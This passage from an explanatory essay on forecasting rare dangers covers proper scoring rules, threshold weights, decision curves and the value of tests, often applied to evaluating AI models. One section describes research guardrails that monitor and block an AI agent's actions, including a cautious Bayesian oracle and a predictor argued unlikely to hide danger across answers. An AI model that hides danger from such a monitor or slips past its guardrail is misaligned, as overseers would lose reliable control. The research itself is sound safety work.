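Jeffrey's answer therefore works for the final number but not for everything that goes into it. That still doesn't justify inflating the number. If rating the unclear cases as 3 instead of 2 raises the probability of a dangerous capability from 2% to 6%, evaluators can publish both figures and say how likely they think each reading is. Readers can't correct for caution that an expert has added to a rating without saying so, especially if the next expert adds more. Anthropic's negative verdict on Mythos 5.1 is an acceptance in Rudner's sense, and without a probability, readers can't apply their own cost ratio.

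### Acting on a cautious upper estimate

A rival proposal deliberately and openly builds the caution into the estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. The guardrail has many theories of how the world works, each weighted by its initial plausibility and how well it fits the data. An ordinary forecast would average the theories' predictions by weight, but the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible.

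The guardrail ranks theories by weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A small example with invented figures shows how much the result depends on α.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.8% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

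The weighted average is 0.58%. If α is 5%, theory C drops out and the cautious estimate is 0.8%. If α is 1%, theory C stays in and the cautious estimate is 50%. A cost ratio of 99 gives a threshold of 1%, so the guardrail would allow the action at 0.58% or 0.8% and block it at 50%.

The method offers a guarantee that an average cannot. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and α is set below δ times the weight that the true theory had before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. This holds even if the process generating the data changes. For data drawn independently from a fixed process, Bengio and colleagues prove that a related estimate eventually stops underestimating the harm, but they do not show how much data that takes.

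The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and α must be very small when there are many of them. With 1,024 theories that start out equally plausible, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.005%. A theory with one part in 20,000 of the total weight could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the run. Over 10,000 runs, guardrails with α near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while those with α near one rejected few actions and the agent died often. Values in between performed about as well as the ordinary weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With the weighted average, the agent never died when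 the threshold for blocking was low enough.

In this test, lowering the threshold on an honest average did what the cautious estimate was meant to do. But the test favored the average, because the agent started with the right theories and the right initial weights, which made its averages as well calibrated as they could be. The best argument for a cautious estimate is that real weights will often be wrong. If theory C deserved a weight of 5% instead of 1%, the average would rise to more than 2.5% and cross the 1% threshold, while a cautious estimate that included C would stay at 50%.

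Even so, the cautious estimate helps very little in deciding whether blocking is worthwhile. The 0.58% average already includes theory C, and blocking at that probability makes sense if R is above about 171. Someone who wants to block the action can argue that R is that high or that theory C deserves more weight. Using the 50% figure with a threshold that already reflects R causes the same double counting as outcome weighting. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because simple theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior could help.

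Later work from the same research program applies caution when setting the threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of harm from another system's actions and rejects any action whose probability of harm exceeds a set level. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that is meant to give the honest weighted average. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. Designers set that limit conservatively to allow for errors in the estimate.

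This arrangement is better because people can inspect and change the limit without distorting the forecast. But a limit on log-odds doesn't reflect how much expected harm an answer adds. A limit of 0.69 blocks any answer that doubles the odds. It treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million the same as a rise from 10% to 18%, although the second adds about 80,000 times as much expected harm. The paper does set a floor that removes the smallest probabilities from the comparison. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and says that cases where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis. A doctor waiting for advice in an emergency would be such a case.

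The design remains theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It mainly argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way across many answers. The argument does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, so such an error could still produce a false reassurance that gets past the guardrail.

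## Choosing a score that counts the errors that matter

The Brier and log scores gave such different results for the misuse detector because they weight mistakes differently across action thresholds. A score's *threshold weight* is how much it counts mistakes at each threshold. Choosing a score means choosing these weights, even for people who use the Brier or log score out of habit.

### A score as a sum of costs

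A single user with cost ratio R acts when the reported probability p is above the threshold c = 1/(1 + R). So far, a false alarm has cost 1 and a false reassurance has cost R. Dividing both costs by 1 + R makes them add up to one without changing the decision.

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| p above c, so the user acts | 0 | c |
| p at or below c, so the user does not act | 1 − c | 0 |

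Now suppose that many people with different thresholds read the same forecast, and let v(c) be the weight given to those with threshold c. If the danger is real, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act, and each loses 1 − c. If there is no danger, everyone with a threshold below p has acted for nothing, and each loses c. Adding up these losses gives two penalties:

If the danger is real: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) v(c) dc

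If there is no danger: ∫₀ᵖ c v(c) dc

This sum is a proper score. If a forecaster believes q and reports q, each user takes the action with the lower expected loss under q. Reporting q is therefore best for every user, and so for the weighted total. If every range of thresholds has some weight, any other report leads some users to the wrong action, so the score is strictly proper.

The converse is more surprising. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a sum of this kind. Write s₁(p) for the penalty when the danger is real and s₀(p) for the penalty when it is not. A forecaster who believes q expects q s₁(p) + (1 − q) s₀(p). Under a proper score this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero:

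q s₁′(q) + (1 − q) s₀′(q) = 0

which rearranges to

s₀′(q)/q = −s₁′(q)/(1 − q)

If we write v(q) for this common value, then s₀ rises at the rate c v(c) and s₁ falls at the rate (1 − c) v(c). Integrating these rates gives the two integrals above. We can also find the weights behind any smooth score by differentiating s₀, the penalty for "no danger", and dividing by c.

Flores and colleagues trace the result through three papers. Shuford, Albert and Massengill wrote proper scores as integrals in 1966, Savage interpreted c as a rate of exchange in 1971, and Schervish recognized in 1989 that each value of c stands for a yes-or-no decision with its own cost ratio. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Reid and Williamson point out that two scores with the same weight function are the same score, so someone who meets an unfamiliar score needs to know only its weights.

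### The weights behind the Brier and log scores

If every threshold has a weight of 1, the integrals are (1 − p)²/2 and p²/2. These are half the Brier score, so the full Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) also lists a weight of 1 for half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state their theorem, which equates the full Brier score with the average cost over evenly spread thresholds, but the factor does appear at the end of the proof in their appendix. The omission doesn't affect rankings, but anyone who reads the Brier score as an average cost will get double the correct figure. For example, a Brier score of 0.02 means an average cost of 0.01.

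The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). The first integral becomes ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −log p, and the second becomes ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −log(1 − p).

These weights explain why the two scores differ so much on rare dangers. Cost ratios above 99 correspond to thresholds below 1%, which get only 1% of the Brier score's weight. The log score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, so for large R each tenfold range of cost ratios gets about the same amount. Thresholds from 0.1% to 1% get about half as much weight as those from 10% to 90% under the log score, but only about a ninetieth as much under the Brier score.

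The weights should also reflect how much people stand to lose. Each user's losses from a miss and a false alarm have been scaled to add up to one, so a user with R = 999 counts no more than a user with R = 99. But if both lose the same amount from a false alarm, the first loses about ten times as much from a miss. The weight at each threshold should therefore be the number of users there multiplied by the sum of each user's two losses before scaling. If everyone loses 1 from a false alarm, that sum is 1 + R, or 1/c.

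### Two forecasters and a 1% danger

Suppose the true rate of some danger is 1%. Forecaster A reports 0.1% for every case, and forecaster B reports 1%. As in the earlier table of wrong reports, A's expected penalty exceeds B's by only 0.000081 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score.

For a user with R = 300, the action threshold is 0.33%. A's report is below it, so a user who trusts A ignores every case and loses an average of 0.01 × 300 = 3.00 false-alarm units per case. B's report is above it, so a user who trusts B always acts and loses an average of 0.99 units, about a third as much.

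| R | Threshold | Cost per case, trusting A | Cost per case, trusting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.96% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.66% | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.11% | 9.00 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two forecasts lead to different actions only when the threshold lies between them, which happens when R is between 99 and 999. A's error does no harm to users outside that range, because those with lower cost ratios ignore the danger whichever forecaster they trust, and those with higher ones always act.

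The same holds for any proper score. If the true probability is q, a user who takes the wrong action at threshold c loses |q − c| on average. The extra penalty for reporting p is the sum of |q − c| v(c) over the thresholds between p and q. With the Brier weight of 2, this sum is (q − p)². A score can therefore penalize A's understatement heavily only if it gives a lot of weight to thresholds between 0.1% and 1%.

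### Asymmetric and beta weights

Elliott and colleagues describe a simple score with the weight 1/c, which emphasizes users who most fear a miss. The penalty is −log p + p − 1 if the danger is real and p if it is not. Its mirror image, with the weight 1/(1 − c), emphasizes users who most fear a false alarm. The two weights add up to the log score's weight, and the two scores add up to the log score. For rare dangers, the first score accounts for almost all of the log score's gap between A and B (0.0140 of 0.0141). Someone who already uses the log score therefore gains little at the low end by switching to the first score. The main change is a much milder penalty for reporting nearly 100% when there is no danger.

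Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, developed asymmetric scores for a different purpose. Under the usual scores, calibrated forecasters expect their worst results when the probability is one half, which makes it hard to compare skill at forecasting common and rare events. Winkler's scores are more comparable across situations. He applied a quadratic version to precipitation forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

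Dividing the Brier score's weight on thresholds by b² below a base rate b and by (1 − b)² above it moves the score's low point from one half to b. With a base rate of 1%, thresholds below 1% then count 9,801 times as much as those above. That ratio stays the same whether a miss is ten or ten thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, so a score built on the base rate is better for comparing skill than for choosing a forecast to act on.

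A more flexible option, which Buja, Stuetzle and Shen proposed in 2005, is to use weights proportional to

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

which is the shape of a beta distribution. Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives the asymmetric score with weight 1/c. Developers can also train forecasting models on any score in the family.

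α and β are hard to choose. Flores and colleagues object that experts can seldom say how widely the weights should spread, and that the location of the peak depends on the scale used. With α = 2 and β = 8, for example, the weights peak at a threshold of 12.5% (R = 7) when plotted against probability, but at 20% (R = 4) when plotted against log-odds. An expert who asked for a score centered on R = 7 would therefore get different weights depending on which scale the statistician used.

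### Scores tailored to one user's options

If a user's options and potential losses are known, they determine the weights. *Tailored Scoring Rules for Probabilities* (Johnstone et al., 2011) proposed scores adapted to the decision-maker's utility function. Lerch and colleagues note that any utility function yields a proper score, calculated by finding which action the forecast would lead the user to take and measuring how well that action turns out.

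The earlier choice between watching, restricting and holding an AI model is an example. Each penalty below is how much more loss the chosen action caused than the best action in hindsight would have.

| Report | Action | Penalty if the danger is real | Penalty if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Nothing | 850 | 0 |
| 0.5% to 1.8% | Watch | 651 | 1 |
| 1.8% to 36% | Restrict | 160 | 10 |
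| Above 36% | Hold | 0 | 100 |

The score puts weight only on the three thresholds at which the action changes: 200 at 0.5%, 500 at 1.8% and 250 at 36%. Each weight is the extra harm that the step up would prevent. Mistakes around 1.8% therefore matter most to this developer, even though the costliest option starts at 36%.

The score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster gets the same penalty for any report between 0.5% and 1.8%. This is reasonable when picking a forecaster for this one decision. The score is a weak basis for paying forecasters, since it gives them no reason to distinguish 0.6% from 1.7%, and another developer with different options might need that distinction.

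### Scores limited to a range of thresholds

For people who can give only a range for R, Flores and colleagues propose counting only the thresholds within it, from a to b, and giving everything outside a weight of zero. To compute the bounded Brier score, first move any forecast outside the range to the nearer bound. Call the result p*. The penalties are then

(1 − p*)² − (1 − b)² if the danger is real

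p*² − a² if there is no danger

Dividing the mean penalty by 2(b − a) gives the average cost over the range. The printed formula again omits the 2. The bounded log score works the same way, with penalties of log b − log p* and log(1 − a) − log(1 − p*). It spreads the weight evenly over log-odds. Its printed formula lacks a minus sign, so copying it gives negative costs.

The table compares A and B with the range set from 0.1% to 1%.

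| Measure | A | B | A is worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00998 | 0.00990 | 0.8% |
| Log score | 0.0701 | 0.0560 | 25% |
| Average cost, from the bounded Brier score | 0.00995 | 0.00545 | 83% |
| Average cost, from the bounded log score | 0.00996 | 0.00388 | 157% |
| Cost at R = 300, in false alarms | 3.00 | 0.99 | 203% |

Restricting the score to this range doesn't change the difference between the forecasters, because their losses at all other thresholds are the same. It removes those shared losses, which made A's error look trivial.

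When forecasts also differ outside the range, bounding can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues tested this on four models that predict breast cancer, using the disputed range of treatment thresholds for tamoxifen, 1.66% to 3%. Three were standard models, and the fourth was a version of XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, that they had modified to focus on a 2% threshold.

| Model | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier | Bounded log |
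|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard models | 0.0263 | 0.155–0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost modified for 2% | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score, but its bounded scores are 18% to 20% better than the others'. A clinic that chose by the ordinary scores would have picked the wrong model for this decision.

The comparison leaves out the obvious option of offering the drug to every woman. The bounded Brier penalty for that policy is (b² − a²) times the share of women who stay healthy, so it cannot exceed 0.00062. That is lower than the penalty for any of the three standard models, so in this range a doctor would have done better to treat everyone than to use any of them. The modified model beats treating everyone, but by less than it beats the standard models.

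### Net benefit and decision curves

Decision curves make this comparison routine. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in medicine in 2006. It rests on *net benefit*, which is the number of dangers caught minus a charge for false alarms, divided by the number of cases:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives/R) / cases

Medical papers usually write the penalty for each false alarm as c/(1 − c), which equals 1/R. A decision curve plots net benefit at each threshold, alongside the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none.

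The detector from the earlier example screened 100,000 conversations and flagged 8 of the 10 harmful ones, along with 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows its net benefit per 100,000 conversations.

| R | Use the detector | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | −990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | −90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

At R = 1,000, the detector is worth as much as catching 7 harmful conversations with no false alarms. It is the best of the three options for R between 125, the break-even point found earlier, and about 49,500. Above that, even 2 misses in 98,992 unflagged conversations are too many. Readers can look up the result for their own R.

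At a fixed threshold, net benefit and expected cost always rank forecasts in the same order. Averaging net benefit evenly over many thresholds is equivalent to weighting the expected cost at each threshold c by 1/(1 − c), which gives more weight to users who fear false alarms. Below a threshold of 1%, this differs from even weighting by no more than about 1%, but over the whole range it emphasizes the wrong users when misses are the main worry.

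Supporters of decision curves have used them to criticize the Brier score. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the score averages over cost ratios that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues reran that 2017 simulation with a million cases, 20% of them positive, and compared eight tests.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Bounded Brier, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
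| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Always negative | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Under the ordinary Brier score, a test that never finds anything does twice as well as the test with the highest net benefit. The bounded score ranks these five tests in the same order as net benefit. So Assel and colleagues were right about the ordinary score, but the problem comes from its even weights, not from proper scoring.

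### Whether extra weight makes good forecasters easier to spot

Weighting a score toward the important region does not necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Lerch and colleagues tested this with forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as the size of a loss. They weighted a region of outcomes, such as all losses above some level, rather than action thresholds, but the lesson applies to both.

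The researchers simulated 100 observations at a time and checked how often a statistical test picked the better of two imperfect forecasts. In one setup, extreme outcomes were more common than a normal distribution implies, and the better forecast partly allowed for this. As the weight moved further into the extremes, tests using the weighted scores picked the better forecast less often, and eventually almost never. With two of the three weighted scores, the tests increasingly picked the worse one. When no observation falls in the weighted region, the forecaster who gave that region the lower probability gets the better score.

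The same thing can happen with A and B. In 100 cases with a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that no danger appears. A then scores at least as well as B under every proper score, so changing the weights cannot make up for the missing cases. One real danger is enough to put B ahead under the Brier score, the log score and the cost at R = 300.

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that weighting could not have helped in the comparisons by Lerch and colleagues, because the competing forecasts were equally good outside the region of interest. Holzmann and Klar instead compared a forecast that was wrong only about low outcomes with one that was equally wrong only about high outcomes. Unweighted scores could not tell the two apart. Scores weighted toward high outcomes favored the forecast that was right about them, though one of these scores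 could no longer distinguish the forecasts when the region was so extreme that it held almost no observations.

They found a similar pattern in 1,525 daily forecasts of Deutsche Bank's share returns. Two models did about equally well overall, but one was better at forecasting losses and the other at forecasting gains. The overall score didn't show this difference, which would matter to an investor worried about losses.

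Weighting the important cases more heavily seems to help when forecasters are good at different things and the sample has enough of those cases to show it. It can mislead when the important cases are so rare that the sample contains few or none, which is usual with catastrophic risks. Reporting the number of real dangers in the sample next to any weighted score would let readers judge which situation they are in.

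### Which score to use

Plotting each forecaster's expected loss against the threshold before choosing any weights shows whether the choice can affect the ranking. If one forecaster's loss is lower at every threshold, that forecaster ranks higher under every proper score, so the weights can matter only if the curves cross.

If R is known, the cost at that R, or equivalently the net benefit, is the most direct measure of what the forecast does for the user. But it depends only on which side of the threshold each report falls on, so at R = 300 a report of 90% scores the same as a report of 1%. If the score is also used to pay or train forecasters, adding a small multiple of the log score makes it strictly proper, which gives them a reason to get the exact number right.

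If R is known only within a range, a single decision-maker who won't learn more about it before acting needs only the R implied by the average loss. The bounded scores are for cases in which R will become clear later or will differ from one decision to the next. When the range is wide, the bounded log score is usually better than the bounded Brier score, which concentrates its weight on the lower cost ratios. With thresholds from 0.1% to 1%, the bounded Brier score puts half its weight on cost ratios between 99 and about 181, while the bounded log score puts half between 99 and about 314.

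If many people with different cost ratios will use the forecast, the score's weights determine how much each person's mistakes count. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a storm forecast used by fishermen, who may drown if they miss a storm, and restaurant owners, who lose revenue if they send staff home and no storm comes. If fishermen stay ashore when the chance of a storm is at least 25%, and restaurants send staff home when it is at least 75%, a forecast of 50% keeps the fishermen ashore and the restaurants fully staffed. Whether a score should weight the two groups equally depends on how many people are in each and what they stand to lose.

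When a danger is rare and the forecast's users are unknown, the log score is a better default than the Brier score because it gives substantial weight to large cost ratios. Bounding it at the most extreme thresholds anyone would plausibly use also keeps a single forecast of zero from making the penalty infinite. Flores and colleagues consider uncertain thresholds normal in practice, yet fewer than 15% of the papers in their survey used any proper score. Publishing the probabilities and outcomes along with the score lets users with other cost ratios calculate their own results.

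## Working out what a forecast or a test is worth

Scores rank forecasts that already exist. Someone deciding whether to commission a forecast or run a test needs to know how much the result would improve the decision, and whether that improvement exceeds the cost. The *value of information* is the expected loss from acting on current information minus the expected loss from acting after seeing the forecast or test result. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for people who model health policies, defines it the same way.

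With the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and R for a false reassurance, the better of not acting and acting on a danger with probability p has an expected cost of

min(pR, 1 − p)

A perfect test would always reveal the right action and reduce this cost to zero, so the formula also gives the *value of perfect information*. At R = 1,000, that value is 0.1 when p is 0.01%, about 1 when p is at the action threshold of 0.0999%, and 0.9 when p is 10%. A test that costs more than this is not worth running, however accurate it is.

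Real tests make mistakes. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it passes. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a medical paper, gives a formula for the value of such a test, which depends on what the user would do without it. In the notation used here:

If the user would not act: p × sensitivity × R − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

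If the user would act: (1 − p) × specificity − p × (1 − sensitivity) × R

In the first case, the test catches dangers that the user would have missed but adds false alarms. In the second, it spares the user some needless precautions but lets some dangers through. If the calculated value is negative, the user is better off ignoring the test, so its value is zero.

### A test that cannot change the decision

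Suppose the probability of danger before testing (the *prior*) is 1% and R is 1,000. The expected loss is 10 from not acting and 0.99 from acting, so acting is best without a test. The table compares two tests, both with a specificity of 95%, on 100,000 such cases, 1,000 of them dangerous.

| | 90% sensitivity | 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases passed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless cases passed | 94,050 | 94,050 |
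| Probability of danger after a clean result | 0.106% | 0.011% |
| Cost per case of acting only on flagged cases | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Cost per case of always acting | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Value of the test | 0 | 0.84 |

A clean result on the first test cuts the probability of danger by almost nine-tenths, but leaves it just above the threshold of 0.0999%. The user should therefore act whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. A clean result on the second test makes it safe not to act.

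The break-even sensitivity is 90.6%, and each percentage point above that is worth 0.1. Better specificity could not make the first test worthwhile, because even if it never raised a false alarm, a clean result would leave a probability of 0.101%, which is still too high.

Ordinary scores barely reflect this difference. If forecasters convert the results into calibrated probabilities, the first test reduces the expected Brier penalty by 13% and the expected log penalty by 41%, compared with always reporting 1%. The second reduces them by 16% and 50%. The first test scores well because it helps people with other cost ratios. It has some value for anyone with R between 5.5 and about 940, and at R = 99 it is worth 0.84. It has no value for a user with R = 1,000, because its result cannot change what that user does.

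A test's value also depends on the prior. For the same user, the 90% test is worth 0.85 at a prior of 0.1%, but even the 99% test is worth nothing at a prior of 10%.

Two tests that are each worth nothing alone can still be useful together. Suppose both have 90% sensitivity, they make their mistakes independently, and the user forgoes precautions only if both come back clean. Together they miss 1% of dangers and are worth 0.79. If both miss the same cases, the second test adds nothing. A laboratory should therefore value its tests as a set, and should find out whether they miss the same cases before relying on their combined results.

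### Why a proper score is a measure of value

The value of a single result has a simple form. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that news which moves a belief across the action threshold is worth the distance from the threshold to the new belief, and that other news is worth nothing. (In false-alarm units, the distance has to be multiplied by 1 + R.)

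A proper score adds up the losses of users with many different thresholds. An honest forecaster with belief q expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is therefore the total loss those users expect from not knowing the answer. The average amount by which evidence lowers this penalty is the value of that evidence to them. The first test above lowers the expected penalty from 0.0099 to 0.0086, so its value, summed over every threshold with the Brier score's weights, is 0.0013. Users with R = 1,000 contribute nothing to this total.

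A forecast or test cannot lower a user's expected payoff if it is free and the user responds to it correctly. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) derives this from the function that gives the user's best expected payoff for each belief. This function is convex (it curves upward), so spreading beliefs out around the prior cannot lower its average.

The idea is as old as the theory of proper scores. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a problem from his 1956 paper "Measures of the value of information". A client pays a weather forecaster according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows, and the forecaster can run experiments at his own expense. McCarthy asked which payments would make the forecaster report honestly and run exactly the experiments the client would choose if the client had to pay for them. The solution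 is to sell the forecaster the client's business, so that he bears the consequences of his own forecasts, and add a fair bet on the weather at the prior odds.

McCarthy mentioned that a colleague had found an error in the case of two possible outcomes, the case that matters most here, but the theory still held. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, credits McCarthy with stating the main theorem on proper scores for any finite number of outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler with proving it in 1971. Also in 1971, Savage showed that each proper score corresponds to a convex function of the forecaster's belief. Every decision problem also produces a convex function, the best expected payoff at each belief, which is why proper scores correspond to decision problems.

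Frankel and Kamenica proved that a measure of information equals the value of that information for some decision if and only if it meets three conditions. The measure must be zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, it must never be negative, and its expected total for two pieces of evidence must not depend on the order in which they arrive.

The third condition rules out an obvious measure, the distance evidence moves a probability. Suppose the probability of a danger starts at 50%, a first test moves it to 25% or 75%, and a second shows for certain whether the danger is real. The first test moves the probability by 0.25 and the second by 0.375 on average, a total of 0.625. A single test that gave the final answer would move it by only 0.5. Evaluators paid by the distance moved would therefore earn more by releasing the same evidence in pieces. Squaring each movement, as the Brier score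 does, gives an average total of 0.25 either way. Frankel and Kamenica show that the measures that pass their test are the only payment schemes that never reward delay.

### When one source is better for everyone

One test can be better than another for some users and worse for others. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every user, whatever their prior and however bad each kind of error would be for them. This holds exactly when someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first.

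The 99% test above passes this check against the 90% test. A user could reproduce the 90% test exactly by ignoring about 9% of the 99% test's flags at random and flagging about 0.5% of its clean results at random. Nobody would want to do this, so no user can prefer the 90% test. A quicker check works for two yes-or-no tests. The better test must raise the odds of danger by at least as large a factor when it flags a case, and lower them by at least as large a factor when it clears one.

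Often neither test wins on both counts. The next table compares a sensitive test with a specific one at a prior of 1%.

| | 99% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected Brier penalty | 4% | 42% |
| Fall in expected log penalty | 27% | 63% |
| Value at R = 10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Value at R = 100 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Value at R = 1,000 | 0.69 | 0 |

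Both scores favor the specific test by a wide margin, but anyone with a cost ratio above 209 should choose the sensitive one. A laboratory that went by Brier score would choose the specific test, which is useless at R = 1,000.

Two proper scores can disagree about which forecaster is better even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts and show that one can match or beat the other under the Brier score yet lose to it under a different proper score. They also prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every bounded proper score, and that the part of a score that measures miscalibration equals the user's regret from taking the forecasts at face value. Every user can therefore safely act on calibrated forecasts, but some may still find them of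 little use.

### Choosing what to ask

A developer can also use value of information to choose between questions before anyone answers them. In the earlier choice between watching, restricting and holding an AI model, restricting had the lowest expected cost for probabilities of danger from 1.8% to 36%. Suppose the developer thinks the danger is 3% likely, and so plans to restrict the model at an expected cost of 19 units. The developer can ask a panel of forecasters one of two questions.

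| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | 22% (1 chance in 20) or 2% | 5% or 1%, equally likely |
| Best action after each | Restrict either way | Restrict at 5%, watch at 1% |
| Fall in expected Brier penalty | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| Value to the developer | 0 | 2 units |

Question A is more informative than Question B by both the Brier and log scores, and its answer might be alarming, but the developer would restrict the model whatever the answer. Question B is worth asking if it costs less than 2 units. Perfect information would be worth 14.5 units, so no study that costs more than that is worth running.

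To use the method, a developer has to say in advance which results would change the plan, how likely each result is and how much the change would save. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, the money is better spent elsewhere. For long-run risks, forecasters also have to find questions that resolve soon enough to be useful.

The calculation should include time as well as money. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* does this for chemical safety tests, which differ in how much uncertainty they leave, how long they take and what they cost. In the example with a 1% prior, the 99% test is worth 0.84, so if waiting for the result causes a loss of 0.9, the user should act without it.

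Spreading effort evenly can also be a mistake. At that prior and R = 1,000, improving a test's sensitivity from 50% to 90% gains nothing, while improving it from 91% to 99% gains 0.8. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, each additional unit of information is worth more than the last. A laboratory would gain more by bringing its test of one model to 99% sensitivity than by bringing its tests of ten models up to 90%, which would gain nothing. Showing that a test has 99% sensitivity takes many known dangerous cases, which adds to the cost.

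Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) proposed a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. It builds on Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures uncertainty by entropy, the log penalty an honest forecaster expects. In Frankel and Kamenica's terms, choosing experiments by how much they reduce entropy means valuing them as the log score's mix of users would. This is a reasonable default for basic research but a poor guide for someone who knows their own threshold.

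### Paying experts to find out

A proper score rewards honest reports, but it may not reward the work needed to make them informative. An expert who does no research can honestly report the prior. Research is worthwhile for the expert only if the expected improvement in the score, converted into money, exceeds the cost of the research to them.

For rare dangers this reward is small. Suppose a client will pay an expert between zero and $100,000, the prior is 1%, and the expert cares only about the average payment. The table shows how much more the expert can expect to earn by running each of the two tests with 95% specificity.

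| Payment rule | 90% sensitivity | 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $129 | $155 |
| Strongest reward for research | $850 | $940 |
| Client's own costs at R = 1,000 | $0 | $84 |

The second rule comes from Li and colleagues (2025). It pays an expert who reports 1% or more $100,000 if the danger is real, and an expert who reports less than 1% $1,010 if there is no danger. Otherwise the expert receives nothing. No other rule within the same limits rewards research more, but this one pays $850 for a test that is worthless to the client. Its only threshold is at the prior, so it pays for evidence according to its value to a user with R = 99. It also gives the expert no reason to distinguish a report of 0.9% from one of 0.01%, even though the client's threshold lies between them.

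The third rule follows McCarthy's solution and makes the expert's losses proportional to the client's. It rewards only useful research, but so weakly that the client would have to raise the maximum payment to about $6 million to cover $5,000 of testing. Selling the expert the whole decision would solve this in theory, but in the earlier biology example the expert would then owe about $3 billion for an overlooked capability. McCarthy acknowledged that the scheme fails if the contractor cannot afford the business. He also pointed out that there is no problem if the client can specify and verify the work, because the client can then pay for it directly. Direct payment seems best for most tests of dangerous capabilities, with a proper score added to encourage honest reporting.

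Most experts also dislike risk, which distorts their reports. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project is 75% likely to succeed. Under a Brier-style rule with a maximum of 100, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, averaging 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer it.

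Shading a forecast toward 50% exaggerates a rare danger. In Liu and Saona's model, an expert who would accept $38,000 in place of a coin toss for $100,000 would report a 1% danger as 2.5% under a Brier rule that pays at most $100,000. This exaggeration could lead to a false alarm even if the expert has no particular fear of missing a danger.

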